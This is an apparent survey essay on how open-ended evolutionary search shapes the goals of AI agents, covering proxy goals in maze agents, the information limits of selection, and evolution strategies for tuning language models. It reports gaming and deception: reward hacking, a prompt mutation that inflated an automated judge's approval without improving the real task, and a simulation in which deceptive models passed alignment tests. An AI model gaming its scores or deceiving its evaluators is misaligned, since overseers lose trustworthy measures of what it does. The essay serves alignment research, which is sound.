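# Shaping the Goals of AI Systems Produced by Open-Ended Search

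## How open-ended search works and where the goals of its products come from

Open-ended search is a way of building computer systems in which a program generates many variants, keeps some of them and varies those again. The designer means it to keep producing new and varied results instead of converging on one best answer. The variants can be small neural networks, robot controllers, pieces of code or whole learning algorithms. The method grew out of artificial life, a field that studies lifelike processes in software, and is modelled on biological evolution, which produced an enormous range of organisms, none of them planned. Most machine learning instead uses what *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) calls directed search, in which the designer writes down a formal objective and an algorithm tunes a list of numbers to meet it.

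Many products of open-ended search are agents that observe, act, and often behave as if they were pursuing a goal. Designers usually care what that goal is, but they cannot write it directly in code. They can only choose the settings of the search, and nobody knows in advance what it will produce.

### One generation of a search

In a hypothetical example, a population of agents moves through mazes. Each agent is a small neural network that takes an image of a maze as input and outputs moves. The designer wants the agents to collect the cheese and stay off certain marked squares, which is the *intended goal*. A simple version of the search repeats four steps.

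1. Vary. The program draws parents from the *archive*, its store of past *candidates* (a candidate is one member of the population, here one network), and makes altered copies of them. The procedure that does the altering is the *variation operator*. The simplest one adds a small random number to each of the network's weights.
2. Evaluate. Each new candidate runs through twenty mazes. It gains a point for every piece of cheese and loses one for every marked square it crosses.
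3. Keep. The best tenth enter the archive and the program discards the rest. The rule that decides this is the *selection criterion*, and its numerical score is the candidate's *fitness*.
4. Repeat, with the survivors as parents. After many rounds each candidate stands at the end of a long *lineage*, or chain of ancestors.

Suppose one candidate collects the cheese in 14 mazes and crosses 2 marked squares, for a fitness of 12, while another collects it in 17 and crosses 1, for a fitness of 16. The second candidate leaves more offspring. Suppose also that the cheese happened to lie in the top-right corner of all twenty mazes. The successful network may respond to cheese, or it may head for the top-right corner whatever is there. Its fitness is 16 either way, and its offspring inherit whichever tendency it had. Heading for the corner is a *proxy goal*, meaning one that earns the same score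 as the intended goal in most training situations but leads to different behavior in others.

Gradient descent, the method behind nearly all large neural networks, works on a single network. It calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, then adjusts all the weights a little to lower it. This requires an error that changes smoothly as the weights change. Selection requires only a score, so the designer can use the result of a game, a person's verdict or the output of a program, and the candidates need not be networks at all. But a score, such as a fitness of 16, doesn't show which weights contributed to it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) classes both gradient descent and genetic algorithms as local search, because both can reach a design only through intermediate designs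 that score better and better, or nearly so. That gives some reason to expect lessons about gradient-trained agents to apply to agents produced by search, but it is not proof, and the maze experiments on goals described below all used gradient-trained agents.

### The main families of methods

The loop described so far is an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, and it tends to fill the archive with near-copies of its best candidate. Several families of methods change one step or another to prevent this.

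In artificial life, researchers build a digital world, such as Tierra or Avida, in which programs copy themselves. Nobody scores the programs. Those that survive and replicate stay, and the others disappear. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, wanted the same openness without the artificial world. Their algorithm, novelty search, keeps a candidate if it behaves unlike earlier candidates, regardless of how well it performs. They tested it on simulated robots in a deceptive maze, where rewarding progress towards the goal leads the search into dead ends. Novelty search found successful navigators in significantly fewer evaluations than a search that rewarded progress. Evolution alone produced the networks that controlled the robots, without gradient training. Because selection never favoured reaching the end of the maze as such, a robot's success there is little reason to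 think it would head for the end of a different maze.

Quality-diversity search uses a score again, but only to compare candidates that behave similarly. *Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and Stanley, 2016) describes methods that divide the space of possible behaviours into niches and look for the best candidate in each, treating all niches as equally important. MAP-Elites is a widely used version. The designer chooses the *behaviour descriptor*, the measured features by which the program sorts candidates into niches. For the maze agents, it might be the square where the agent ends up and the number of marked squares it crossed on the way.

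Other methods vary the environments as well as the agents, so the mazes change while the population improves. The usual example is POET, which pairs agents with evolving obstacle courses. Many of these systems combine search with gradient-based training. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) discusses AdA, an agent that learned by reinforcement learning (training on rewards, here with gradients) in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible task variants. An automatic search prioritized tasks the agent stood to learn from, while gradients shaped the agent itself.

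Population-based training uses gradient descent to set a network's weights, and copying and mutation to set such things as the learning rate. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) trained many networks in parallel. From time to time, the program replaced the weights and training settings of a weaker network with those of a better one, then changed the settings at random. The score used to decide which networks to copy can differ from the one that gradient descent optimizes.

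Finally, in automated algorithm discovery, the candidates are programs. A large language model often serves as the variation operator, since it can rewrite a parent program more sensibly than random edits would. Hughes and colleagues cite FunSearch, which evolved programs that embody new mathematical results, and Eureka, which evolved reward functions for controlling complex movement. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine are systems of the same kind. Gradient descent trained the language model in these systems, and selection decides which programs survive.

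### What "open-ended" means

Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness relative to an observer. A system produces a sequence of artifacts (maze agents, say), and the observer, having seen the first *t* of them, predicts a later one, number *T*. Write ℓ(*t*, *T*) for the error of that prediction. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

- Novelty: for every *t* and every *T* > *t* there is some *T*′ > *T* with E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]. A less predictable artifact is always still to come.
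- Learnability: for every *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]. Having seen more of the sequence helps.

A television showing random noise fails on novelty, because nothing surprises the observer once they have learned the distribution. If someone keeps switching the set to arbitrary new distributions, it fails on learnability, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A system that designs aircraft might be open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which cannot learn the principles, or for a superintelligent alien, which would find nothing new. It also depends on the time span. AdA's novelty began to level off after about a month of training, so Hughes and colleagues call it finitely open-ended, with a horizon of roughly that length.

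*A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) gives a less demanding definition, under which a process is open-ended if, from time to time and without end, it produces something that an observer considers new. Writers on artificial life often distinguish kinds of novelty. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) uses a scheme by Banzhaf and colleagues that separates variation within a model of the system, innovation that changes the model, and change in the terms in which the model is written. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) presents a stricter definition that excludes mere variation. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a working measure that scores a simulation by how little its current frame resembles any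 earlier frame. This is easy to compute but captures only visual novelty.

*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (Zhu and Van Roy, 2026) raises the sharper objection that an agent can produce novel and learnable behaviour forever without getting better at anything. It proposes measuring useful information instead, and does so in the bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly picks an action *A* and receives a reward that depends on an unknown parameter θ. The "bit-equivalent" of a reward level ρ is the smallest mutual information I(θ; *A*) that allows an expected reward of at least ρ, that is, how much one must know about the environment to do that well. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep this quantity, averaged over time, growing in proportion to time. A bandit with finitely many actions is never open-ended, because identifying one of |𝒜| actions takes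 at most log |𝒜| of information, however long the agent plays.

*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) still finds no full consensus on a definition of open-endedness. A loose definition is enough for the purpose of influencing goals, because none of the stricter ones concerns what the candidates pursue. In this loose sense, an open-ended search is one meant to keep producing new and varied candidates. A series of maze agents that trample marked squares in ever more inventive ways could satisfy Hughes and colleagues' stricter conditions. Hughes and colleagues also note that novelty and learnability do not guarantee that a search has covered every possibility, citing superhuman Go programs that lost to strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn. A long and varied run is therefore weak evidence that the bad cases have already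 appeared.

### Three levels of objectives

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three things that are often all called "the objective." The *ideal objective* is whatever the experimenter hopes to get from the search, including, at least implicitly, that it should do no harm. The *explicit incentives* are the optimization pressure the experimenter builds to drive the search. If the search produces agents that can learn, those agents develop *agent incentives*, which they in effect optimize. Human evolution shows how agent incentives can differ from explicit ones. Evolution's explicit incentive is survival and reproduction, but people have hunger and sexual desire, which served reproduction in the ancestral environment and now lead as readily to obesity and birth control.

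Hubinger and colleagues made similar distinctions for machine learning in general. In their terms, the base objective is the criterion that training applies. A trained system may itself be an optimizer, meaning that it searches through possible plans or actions and picks those that score well on an objective represented inside it. They call this the mesa-objective. The behavioural objective is the one that the system appears, from its behaviour, to be optimizing.

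| Ecoffet and colleagues | Plain term | Hubinger and colleagues | In the maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective | Intended goal | The programmers' intended goal | Collect cheese, stay off marked squares |
| Explicit incentives | Selection criterion | Base objective | One point per cheese, minus one per marked square |
| Agent incentives | Agent's goal | Mesa-objective if represented inside, behavioural objective if read off from conduct | The cheese, or perhaps the corner |

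There are two gaps between the rows. Closing the first, between what the programmers intend and the base objective, is the *outer alignment* problem. One way to fail at this is *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well on the criterion without doing what it was meant to measure. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, gives the example of a cleaning robot whose fitness counts each mess it cleans up, so it does best by making new ones. Lehman treats harmful side effects as a separate problem with the same source. In that case, the criterion describes the task correctly but leaves out other things that matter, such as not breaking a vase along the way. A maze score that counted cheese but left out the marked squares would have this fault.

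Closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective is the *inner alignment* problem. The problem shows up in behavior as *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system competently pursues a proxy goal in situations where that goal differs from the intended one. The maze agent that runs to an empty corner is an example. Its points were already awarded correctly, so a better formula for them would not have helped.

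This mapping is a simplification. Outer alignment makes most sense where the criterion is an attempt to write down the intended goal. Ecoffet and colleagues observe that in open-ended search, the explicit incentive is often instead a guess about which creative pressures will eventually produce what the designer wants. Selection for reproductive success, for example, produced intelligence even though the criterion encodes nothing about intelligence. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that alignment here cannot mean matching a policy to a fixed reward, because the values of such a system emerge from the dynamics of the whole process. That seems right for an artificial-life world, but too strong for quality-diversity search and most algorithm discovery, where somebody does write a score and can write it well or badly.

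Not everyone agrees that the inner gap is always bad. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that nearly everything of moral worth in human life exists because people stopped serving evolution's criterion, and that a designer might even want agents to outgrow theirs. But evolution had no intentions that this could frustrate, and the people who judge the outcome are themselves products of evolution. The designer of the maze agents is in a worse position, because an agent that outgrows its score for cheese has no particular reason to keep avoiding marked squares.

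### When a product has a goal

Some products of search have no goal in any useful sense. If an evolutionary search finds a faster sorting algorithm, the algorithm has a purpose, because selection optimized it for speed, but it doesn't pursue any goal. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which holds water in because a person designed it to and runs no optimization of its own. One can always invent a behavioural objective for an object like this, such as "behave exactly like a bottle cap", but that objective doesn't help predict what the object will do.

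Ascribing a goal to a maze agent, by contrast, does predict where it will go when the maze changes. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces the cheese task to a 2019 suggestion by Evan Hubinger. Langosco, Koch and colleagues turned the suggestion into an experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained agents by gradient-based reinforcement learning, with no selection among candidates, in randomly generated mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese to random places, the agents still navigated the mazes competently and still went to the corner. Letting the cheese appear in a wider region during training helped, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

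Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test for when such behaviour deserves the word "goal". It compares two explanations of an agent's path τ. On the "agent" explanation the path comes from pursuing some reward function *R*, and on the "device" explanation it comes from some policy *d* with no optimization behind it:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η_agt(R)  and  p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η_dev(d)

The two η terms are prior weights on the possible rewards and policies. If p_agt exceeds p_dev on average in the new environment but the agent earns little of the intended reward, it has misgeneralized its goal. We can then use Bayes' rule to infer which *R* it seems to be pursuing. The result depends on the priors, so an analyst who gives "reach the corner" zero prior weight will not identify it as the agent's goal.

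Describing an agent as having a single goal may be a simplification. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined one of these networks, with 3.5 million parameters, which had seen cheese only in the top-right five-by-five region during training. In some new mazes it went to the cheese, and in others it ignored the cheese and went to the top-right corner. An agent's "goal" is a summary of what its behaviour shows it to be pursuing, especially in new situations, and that summary can include more than one goal.

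An agent that learns may have something more definite, an internal reward. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained a population of 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in the video game *Quake III Arena*. The game awards points for events such as capturing a flag, and each agent had its own rule for turning those points into reward. Evolution set these rules by replacing agents that won less often with mutated versions of those that won more. Reinforcement learning then trained each agent's policy on its own reward. A researcher can inspect an agent's rule to see how much reward it gets for capturing a flag. This is useful, but it doesn't establish what the agent pursues, since the maze experiments show that a policy can learn to pursue something other than the reward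 that trained it. Combining evolution with learning also adds another possible mismatch, because the evolved reward may itself differ from winning.

### Why the designer's influence is indirect

Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer of an open-ended search to the regulator of an economy, who sets incentives and conditions but leaves others to make the products. The comparison fits partly because selection acts on behaviour. Two agents that behave alike in every evaluation maze have the same fitness, even if they would behave differently elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues also note that once the search has finished, a product's behaviour depends on its own internal workings and no longer on the criterion used to select it.

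The link between the selection criterion and the products' goals becomes less direct as the search runs. Each generation's survivors produce the next, and in many systems they also compete with one another and form part of one another's environment, so a small early change can have large effects much later. Some searches make the link even less direct by varying a genome that builds the network, as DNA builds a brain, instead of varying the network itself. The designer cannot simply fix this by selecting more strongly for the criterion, because pressure towards an objective can keep a search from reaching it, as Lehman and Stanley's deceptive maze shows. Hughes and colleagues consider it an open problem to direct an open-ended system effectively while keeping it open-ended.

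Indirect influence can be strong. By choosing every parent, breeders turned wolves into dogs and, in an example Ecoffet and colleagues cite, made foxes tame in only 30 generations. Ecoffet and colleagues also cite the cane toads in Australia. People chose only the first toads to release, and the toads did great ecological damage without reducing the problem they were supposed to solve.

The designer's decisions roughly follow the order of the loop. The designer first sets the selection criterion, which includes what a maze agent gets points for and whether it loses one point or its place in the archive for crossing a marked square. The next decision is how to design the environments, especially where to put the cheese and how often a marked square sits on the shortest route to it. The designer also chooses a diversity measure, which determines the kinds of agent the archive keeps room for.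 The source of variation may be random noise, or a language model that brings in tendencies from its own training. The designer must also decide how to control reproduction, because if agents can copy themselves, traits that help them multiply can spread even if the selection criterion doesn't favor them. Finally, the designer decides which tests a candidate must pass before anyone uses it, and how to correct it, or its whole lineage, if it fails them.

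## Which alignment tools remain when no gradient shapes the system

Most methods for influencing what an AI system pursues were developed for use with gradient descent. A search by mutation and selection never computes how each weight affects behaviour, and some candidates are programs with no weights. Most of the methods can still be used in some form, because each combines a judgement about behaviour with a procedure for changing the system, and usually only the procedure needs a gradient.

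### The usual tools

Imitation learning uses gradient descent to make a network assign a higher probability to each action in recordings of a person doing the task. A search can instead select candidates by how often their moves match the person's, but that count loses detail. A recording of 50 moves gives gradient descent 50 separate corrections, each traced back to the weights. A fitness of 38 matches out of 50 doesn't show which moves were wrong, and the 12 misses may be the moves where the person stepped around a marked square.

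Learning from human feedback carries over more easily. People compare pairs of outputs, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which output they prefer. Training the reward model takes gradients, but a search can then use it unchanged as a selector, because it only has to score the candidates. Developers usually add a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a system's output probabilities have moved from those of a trusted original. A search can subtract the same penalty from fitness if a trusted original exists, but there isn't one for a population of maze agents that began with random weights.

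A penalty on internal activations discourages some pattern inside the network, perhaps one that researchers associate with deception. Selection can apply this penalty by measuring the pattern during evaluation and lowering the candidate's fitness, without the path back to the weights that gradient descent needs. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar approach as future work, in which language models are tuned on internal measures such as their confidence. The penalty is less effective when the search also varies the architecture, because a pattern found in one candidate may have no counterpart in the next. It cannot be used when the candidates are ordinary programs, which have no activations.

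If the search produced a differentiable network, developers can fine-tune it (train it further) like any other, even though the search used no gradients. If it produced a program, they have to edit the program or search again.

### What selection adds

Selection can also use criteria that gradient descent cannot. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent language models that compute entirely in integers. Such a model's output changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero or undefined almost everywhere, but its score is as easy to compute as any other model's.

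A score can also cover a candidate's whole life. The maze designer could let each agent learn through a thousand mazes and count only the marked squares it crosses in the last hundred. A reinforcement learning algorithm would have to estimate which of many thousands of earlier moves contributed to the result. Selection avoids this hard problem because it scores the whole agent, including the way it learns, but each score requires a full lifetime of computation.

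The search program can also reject candidates outright. Under the original maze score, an agent that collects 19 pieces of cheese and crosses two marked squares (fitness 17) beats one that collects 16 and crosses none. If the program instead discards every agent that crosses a marked square, no amount of cheese can make up for a crossing. A large penalty in gradient training approximates this, but it only pushes the network away from the behaviour, whereas a rejected agent leaves no descendants.

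Rejection can remove only the systems whose faults the evaluation reveals. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) models alignment testing as selection on a population whose members inherit beliefs with mutation. Most of the simulated strategies ended in deceptive models that scored highly and had low true value. No single remedy kept deceptive beliefs from taking over without greatly reducing fitness, whereas combining more capable evaluators with tests that changed over time did. Because the modellers decided how deception and testing interact, the result illustrates the danger but does not show how common it would be.

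### How little one selection event conveys

Suppose the program tests 100 mutants of one maze agent and keeps the best. There are 100 possible outcomes, so the selection conveys at most log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits, however many weights each mutant has. Keeping the best ten raises the limit to the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible sets of ten, about 44 bits, or 4.4 bits per survivor.

Selection that keeps one candidate in a hundred conveys at most about 6,600 bits over a thousand rounds, which is less than a kilobyte. The maze network's 3.5 million parameters take up about 14 megabytes at 32 bits each. One gradient step on that network produces 3.5 million numbers, which are noisy and far from independent but still provide much more guidance than selection does. Selection therefore leaves most of a candidate's internal structure to the starting population, the variation operator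 and chance.

Ties lower the figure further. If 50 of the 100 mutants share the top score and the program picks one of them at random, the criterion provides log₂(100/50) = 1 bit of information. If those 50 contain the same mix of cheese-seekers and corner-runners as the full hundred, none of that information indicates which goal to prefer.

There is a related limit on how far one round can shift behaviour. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses it for best-of-*n* selection, where a language model writes *n* answers and a scorer picks one, but it applies equally to *n* independent mutants of one parent. Let *u* be the share of all possible mutants that a given mutant outscores. For an ordinary mutant, *u* is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the winner of *n*, it has density *n*·*u*ⁿ⁻¹, which piles up near 1. If there are no ties, the KL divergence between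 these two distributions is

log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

For *n* = 100 that is 3.6 in natural units, or 5.2 bits. Wahi points out that a small shift can still be bad, because an exploit may lie very close to where the search began. If one mutant in a hundred can score without doing the task, a batch of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one such mutant, and selection will keep it if it scores best. Wahi also describes a production system in which the search edited a prompt but not the model's weights. One mutation adopted vocabulary that an automated judge favoured, which raised the judge's approval rate for the system's reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision at finding defects, its real task, did not change.

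### Evolution strategies and the gradient they estimate

The contrast between selection and gradients is less sharp than these figures suggest. Evolution strategies (ES) are the clearest case. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) describes how the name meant plain selection between one parent and one mutated offspring in the 1960s. Modern versions keep a single parent network with weights θ. In each round, the program makes *N* copies and adds noise σε to each one, where ε is a list of independent standard normal numbers and σ sets the size of the noise. It scores the copies, moves the parent towards the noise that scored well and away from the noise that scored badly, and discards all the copies, including the best.

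This procedure climbs the average fitness of the parent's noisy copies, E[*F*(θ + σε)]. To see why, write *x* = θ + σε for the weights of a copy and *p*(*x*) for their normal density, which is centred on θ. The average is then

E[*F*(θ + σε)] = ∫ *F*(*x*) *p*(*x*) d*x*

Only *p* depends on θ. Differentiating a normal density with respect to its centre gives ∇*p* = *p*·(*x* − θ)/σ², which equals *p*·ε/σ. Therefore

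∇E[*F*(θ + σε)] = E[*F*(θ + σε) ε] / σ

The program can estimate the right-hand side by averaging over the copies, because it contains scores and noise but no derivative of *F*. For example, suppose a network has one weight and σ = 0.1, and the copy with ε = +1 scores 16 while the copy with ε = −1 scores 12. The average of score times noise is (16 − 12)/2 = 2, and dividing by σ gives 20. This equals the slope between the two copies, which differ by 4 in fitness and 0.2 in weight. Because the noise averages to zero, subtracting a fixed baseline from every score doesn't change the expected direction.

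Even a search that accepts or rejects whole mutants can follow a gradient. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a single network *x* with a loss *U*, where lower is better. Each step adds independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every weight. The program accepts the change with probability min(1, e^(−βΔ*U*)), so it always accepts an improvement and sometimes accepts a setback. For small mutations the weights follow

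d*x*/d*t* = −(βσ²/2) ∇*U*(*x*) + noise

which is gradient descent with learning rate βσ²/2 plus random jitter. Averaged over many independent runs, the jitter cancels. If the program never accepts a setback (β = ∞), the weights still move down the gradient, but at a speed that no longer depends on its steepness. Whitelam and colleagues also saw the correspondence in simulations with mutations of finite size, in both shallow and deep networks.

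The proof excludes many kinds of search because it assumes a single network, a deterministic loss and small Gaussian mutations. Whitelam and colleagues note that schemes with interacting populations or changing architectures do not reduce to simple gradient descent. The expansion behind the proof also requires a loss that varies smoothly with the weights, whereas a count of cheese changes in whole steps. Novelty search and language models that rewrite programs fit the assumptions even less. For searches that meet the assumptions, findings about gradient-trained agents, including their tendency to pick up proxy goals, should largely carry over.

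Modern ES also differs from selection in that it averages over all the noisy copies instead of keeping only the best, which affects the designer's tools. Dailey and colleagues tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters on small Sudoku puzzles, using 30 noisy copies per round. Partway through training, every copy scored worse than the parent, yet the parent kept improving. They explain that random steps in high dimensions have nearly the same length, so all the copies lose about the same amount of score for straying from the parent, and the remaining differences between them still indicate which directions are better. Averaging over *N* copies preserves that signal while reducing the noise by a factor of the square root of *N*. Moving toward only the best of the 30 copies, with the step scaled down to the size of a normal update, also improved the parent, but by less.

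Rejection works differently in ES. Copies never have descendants, so a low score for a copy that tramples marked squares only pushes the parent away from that copy. The updated parent is the network that survives, and the program has not yet tested it. A designer who wants a firm rule has to test each updated parent and undo the update if it fails.

### Evolution strategies on language models

Until recently, researchers used ES on networks with at most a few million weights, with populations of 10,000 or more. Qiu and colleagues applied it to all the weights of language models with up to 14 billion parameters, using a population of 30 noisy copies. Gradient descent had already trained these models, and ES only fine-tuned them. Each copy answered the training questions without random sampling, so differences in score came entirely from the noise in the weights. The program rescaled the scores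 in each round to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The main test was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Qiu and colleagues compared ES with several gradient-based methods, including GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples a group of answers to each question and makes the better ones more likely. ES scored higher than the gradient methods on all seven models. With ES, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 10.0% to 60.5%, compared with 43.8% for the best gradient method, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 8.1% to 61.2%, compared with 51.3%. Qiu and colleagues used the same ES settings throughout but ran a small search for good settings for each gradient method.

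In another test, Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model only for the brevity of its answers. With little or no KL penalty, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, a plain case of reward hacking. Without any penalty, ES reached similar rewards and showed no such behaviour. At one setting, ES averaged a reward of 0.889 and a KL divergence of 0.274 from the original model. GRPO without a penalty averaged a reward of 0.867 and a divergence of 0.861, even when the runs that hacked were excluded. Qiu and colleagues explain that ES optimizes the average reward over a neighbourhood of weights, and the weights near a hacked solution usually score poorly. They also suggest that ES-tuned models are less likely to lose the base model's ethical guardrails.

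Commenters on a forum summary, *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*, doubted this. One argued that ES estimates the same gradient as reinforcement learning, so it should hack rewards about as much. The commenter then accepted that finite noise smooths the objective, but saw no reason why noise should disrupt hacks more than honest solutions. That objection seems right. Producing a string of nonsense symbols may well depend on finely tuned weights, but a maze agent's habit of heading for the top-right corner could be simpler and more robust to noise than recognizing cheese, and smoothing would then favour the habit. The brevity test covers only one reward and one kind of hack. The commenter proposed a direct test of the explanation, which is to measure how quickly reward falls as the weights move away from a hacked solution.

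Attempts to replicate the accuracy findings have had mixed results. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tuned two smaller models on four tasks and found GRPO ahead in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by three or four points. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) found ES ahead on all four of its tasks when ES ran for 300 rounds. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that GRPO improved first-try accuracy more on average. But ES did better when a model had 16 or 32 tries at a problem, which suggests that ES preserves a wider range of solutions.

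The population of 30 is not a fixed requirement either. Ba and colleagues found that larger models need fewer copies. Cho and Han, in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that a graded reward can work with *N* = 1, while a pass/fail reward often needs about 30. They attribute most of the gap to how the reward is designed and rescaled. A pass/fail reward often gives the copies the same score, and tied scores give the search no direction.

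A designer concerned with goals should probably pay more attention to how ES changes traits that nobody scores. Hoy and colleagues found that ES moved a model's weights about 90 times as far as GRPO did for similar accuracy. In directions that hardly affect the score, ES takes a random walk whose squared distance grows as α²*dT*/*N*, where α is the step size, *d* the number of weights and *T* the number of rounds. After training on four tasks in turn, the ES model's score on a general-knowledge test had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO model's had risen to 78.3%. But on an instruction-following test, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. Abdi and colleagues saw accuracy on an earlier skill fall by about 10% from its best level, and it kept falling after performance on the new task had stopped improving.

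Researchers dispute whether the drift causes the forgetting. Ba and colleagues found that a small set of larger weight changes accounts for the gains from ES and that most of the movement has little effect on behaviour. They attribute the forgetting to overfitting on small training sets. Cognizant (2026), the company where several of Qiu's co-authors work, reports that a similar drop of 8% later reversed, and that GRPO sometimes forgets as much or more. These benchmarks measure knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, so they don't test the suggestion about ethical guardrails. For now, it is safer to assume that a tendency missing from the criterion may drift. If the maze score ignored marked squares, a parent that began by avoiding them could lose the habit without any pressure to do so.

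### The argument from human evolution

According to a well-known argument, natural selection was already a test of shaping goals through open-ended search, and the result was bad. The argument has four steps.

1. Natural selection optimized humans for inclusive genetic fitness, meaning success in passing on their genes, both through their own offspring and by helping others who carry the same genes.
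2. Humans do not pursue inclusive genetic fitness. Many use contraception, for example.
3. Optimizing an AI for some goal X resembles natural selection in the ways that matter.
4. So we should not expect an AI optimized for X to pursue X.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, argued that technology, including contraception, arrived in one burst that was very fast compared with natural selection, and that many of the conditions that had kept human behaviour in line with fitness failed at once. On this view, good behaviour during a long period of slow progress gives little assurance that it will continue.

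The essay that quotes Yudkowsky rejects the first premise. It describes a breeder selecting for light colour in a population of 100 moths, where the gene variant for lightness has a frequency of 0.6. The breeder lets all the light moths breed, along with three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. This raises the frequency of the light variant to 0.675, and the calculated fitness is 45 for the light variant and 32.5 for the dark one. But the breeder was selecting for lightness, and the fitness figures only measure how strongly. In nature, the favoured trait keeps changing. Soot from English factories favoured dark moths, and cleaner air later favoured light ones. The essay argues that if selection acts on traits, humans have kept the traits it favoured, since most still want sex, want children and protect the children they have. People also limited their families by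 infanticide and neglect long before modern contraception. On this view, an AI selected steadily for one thing might be more reliable than humans.

This corrects the first premise, but it is less reassuring than the essay takes it to be. The designer of the maze agents cannot see a goal the way the moth breeder can see lightness, and an agent that keeps pursuing whatever earned its score may be pursuing the corner. The conclusion should therefore be that an AI will tend to pursue whatever earned its score in the environments where selection took place, which may or may not be X.

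Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputes the third premise. The "sharp left turn" is a feared moment when an AI's abilities leap ahead and its alignment fails to keep up, as some say happened with humans. Pope attributes the human leap to a peculiarity of evolution. A brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes one step. Nearly all of that learning used to be lost at death. Once culture could pass on even a ten-thousandth of it, culture changed about 100,000 times faster than genes. Pope argues that to repeat this, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose objective doesn't refer to human values, give it billions of times more optimization than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. Pope considers this absurd as engineering because a single large training run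 uses computing power far better.

Pope's argument is about sudden leaps in ability, so even if it is correct, the risk of proxy goals remains. The maze agents were trained by gradient descent, without evolution or a leap in ability, and they still ran to the corner.

Selective breeding is a closer comparison to open-ended search than wild evolution is, because breeders, like developers, choose both the selection criterion and the conditions. Dogs are a fairly encouraging precedent, but a dog's genome contains no concept of what people would want from an ideal companion, so breeders could only favour tendencies that happened to please them. Large language models do represent such concepts, which they learned from text by gradient descent. The comparison is therefore more encouraging for a search that starts from a language model than for one that evolves small networks from random weights.

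### When the search is evolutionary and a designer sets the criterion

Critics of the argument mostly had gradient-trained systems in mind, and some of their objections are weaker when the search evolves its candidates. The first premise holds better here than in nature because the maze program applies the same written score in every generation. It therefore makes sense to say that the search optimizes for that score. But if the mazes evolve along with the agents, the traits that earn points can change, as the favoured moth colour did, even though the formula stays the same.

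How far the third premise holds depends on what offspring inherit. Suppose each genome builds a new agent, the agent learns over millions of moves, and the program then discards everything it learned. This setup has the structure Pope describes, and if evolution also supplies the agent's internal reward, nobody has written the intended goal into the learner. The agents would gain abilities quickly if they found a way to pass on what they had learned, for instance by leaving records that later agents could read. Population-based training avoids this loss between generations because the program copies learned weights from the start. An ordinary search over fixed networks has no lifetime learning to lose.

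Yudkowsky's point about speed also applies differently here, because a designer who controls reproduction can pause the search. When abilities jump, the designer can put the agents into new mazes and select again before going on, whereas natural selection could not halt the spread of contraception until humans had evolved to suit it. The designer loses this advantage once the agents reproduce without permission or change their surroundings faster than the designer can test them.

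Because of the information limit, a designer can select a goal that some candidates already have much more easily than build one, provided the criterion and the mazes distinguish that goal from its proxies. If one maze agent in a hundred already goes to the cheese wherever it lies, a test that separates it from the corner-runners can pick it out in a single round, using less than 7 bits. If no agent does, selection has to assemble the tendency from mutations, a few bits at a time, and every intermediate step must score well enough to survive.

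## Predicting what selection does to the goals agents inherit

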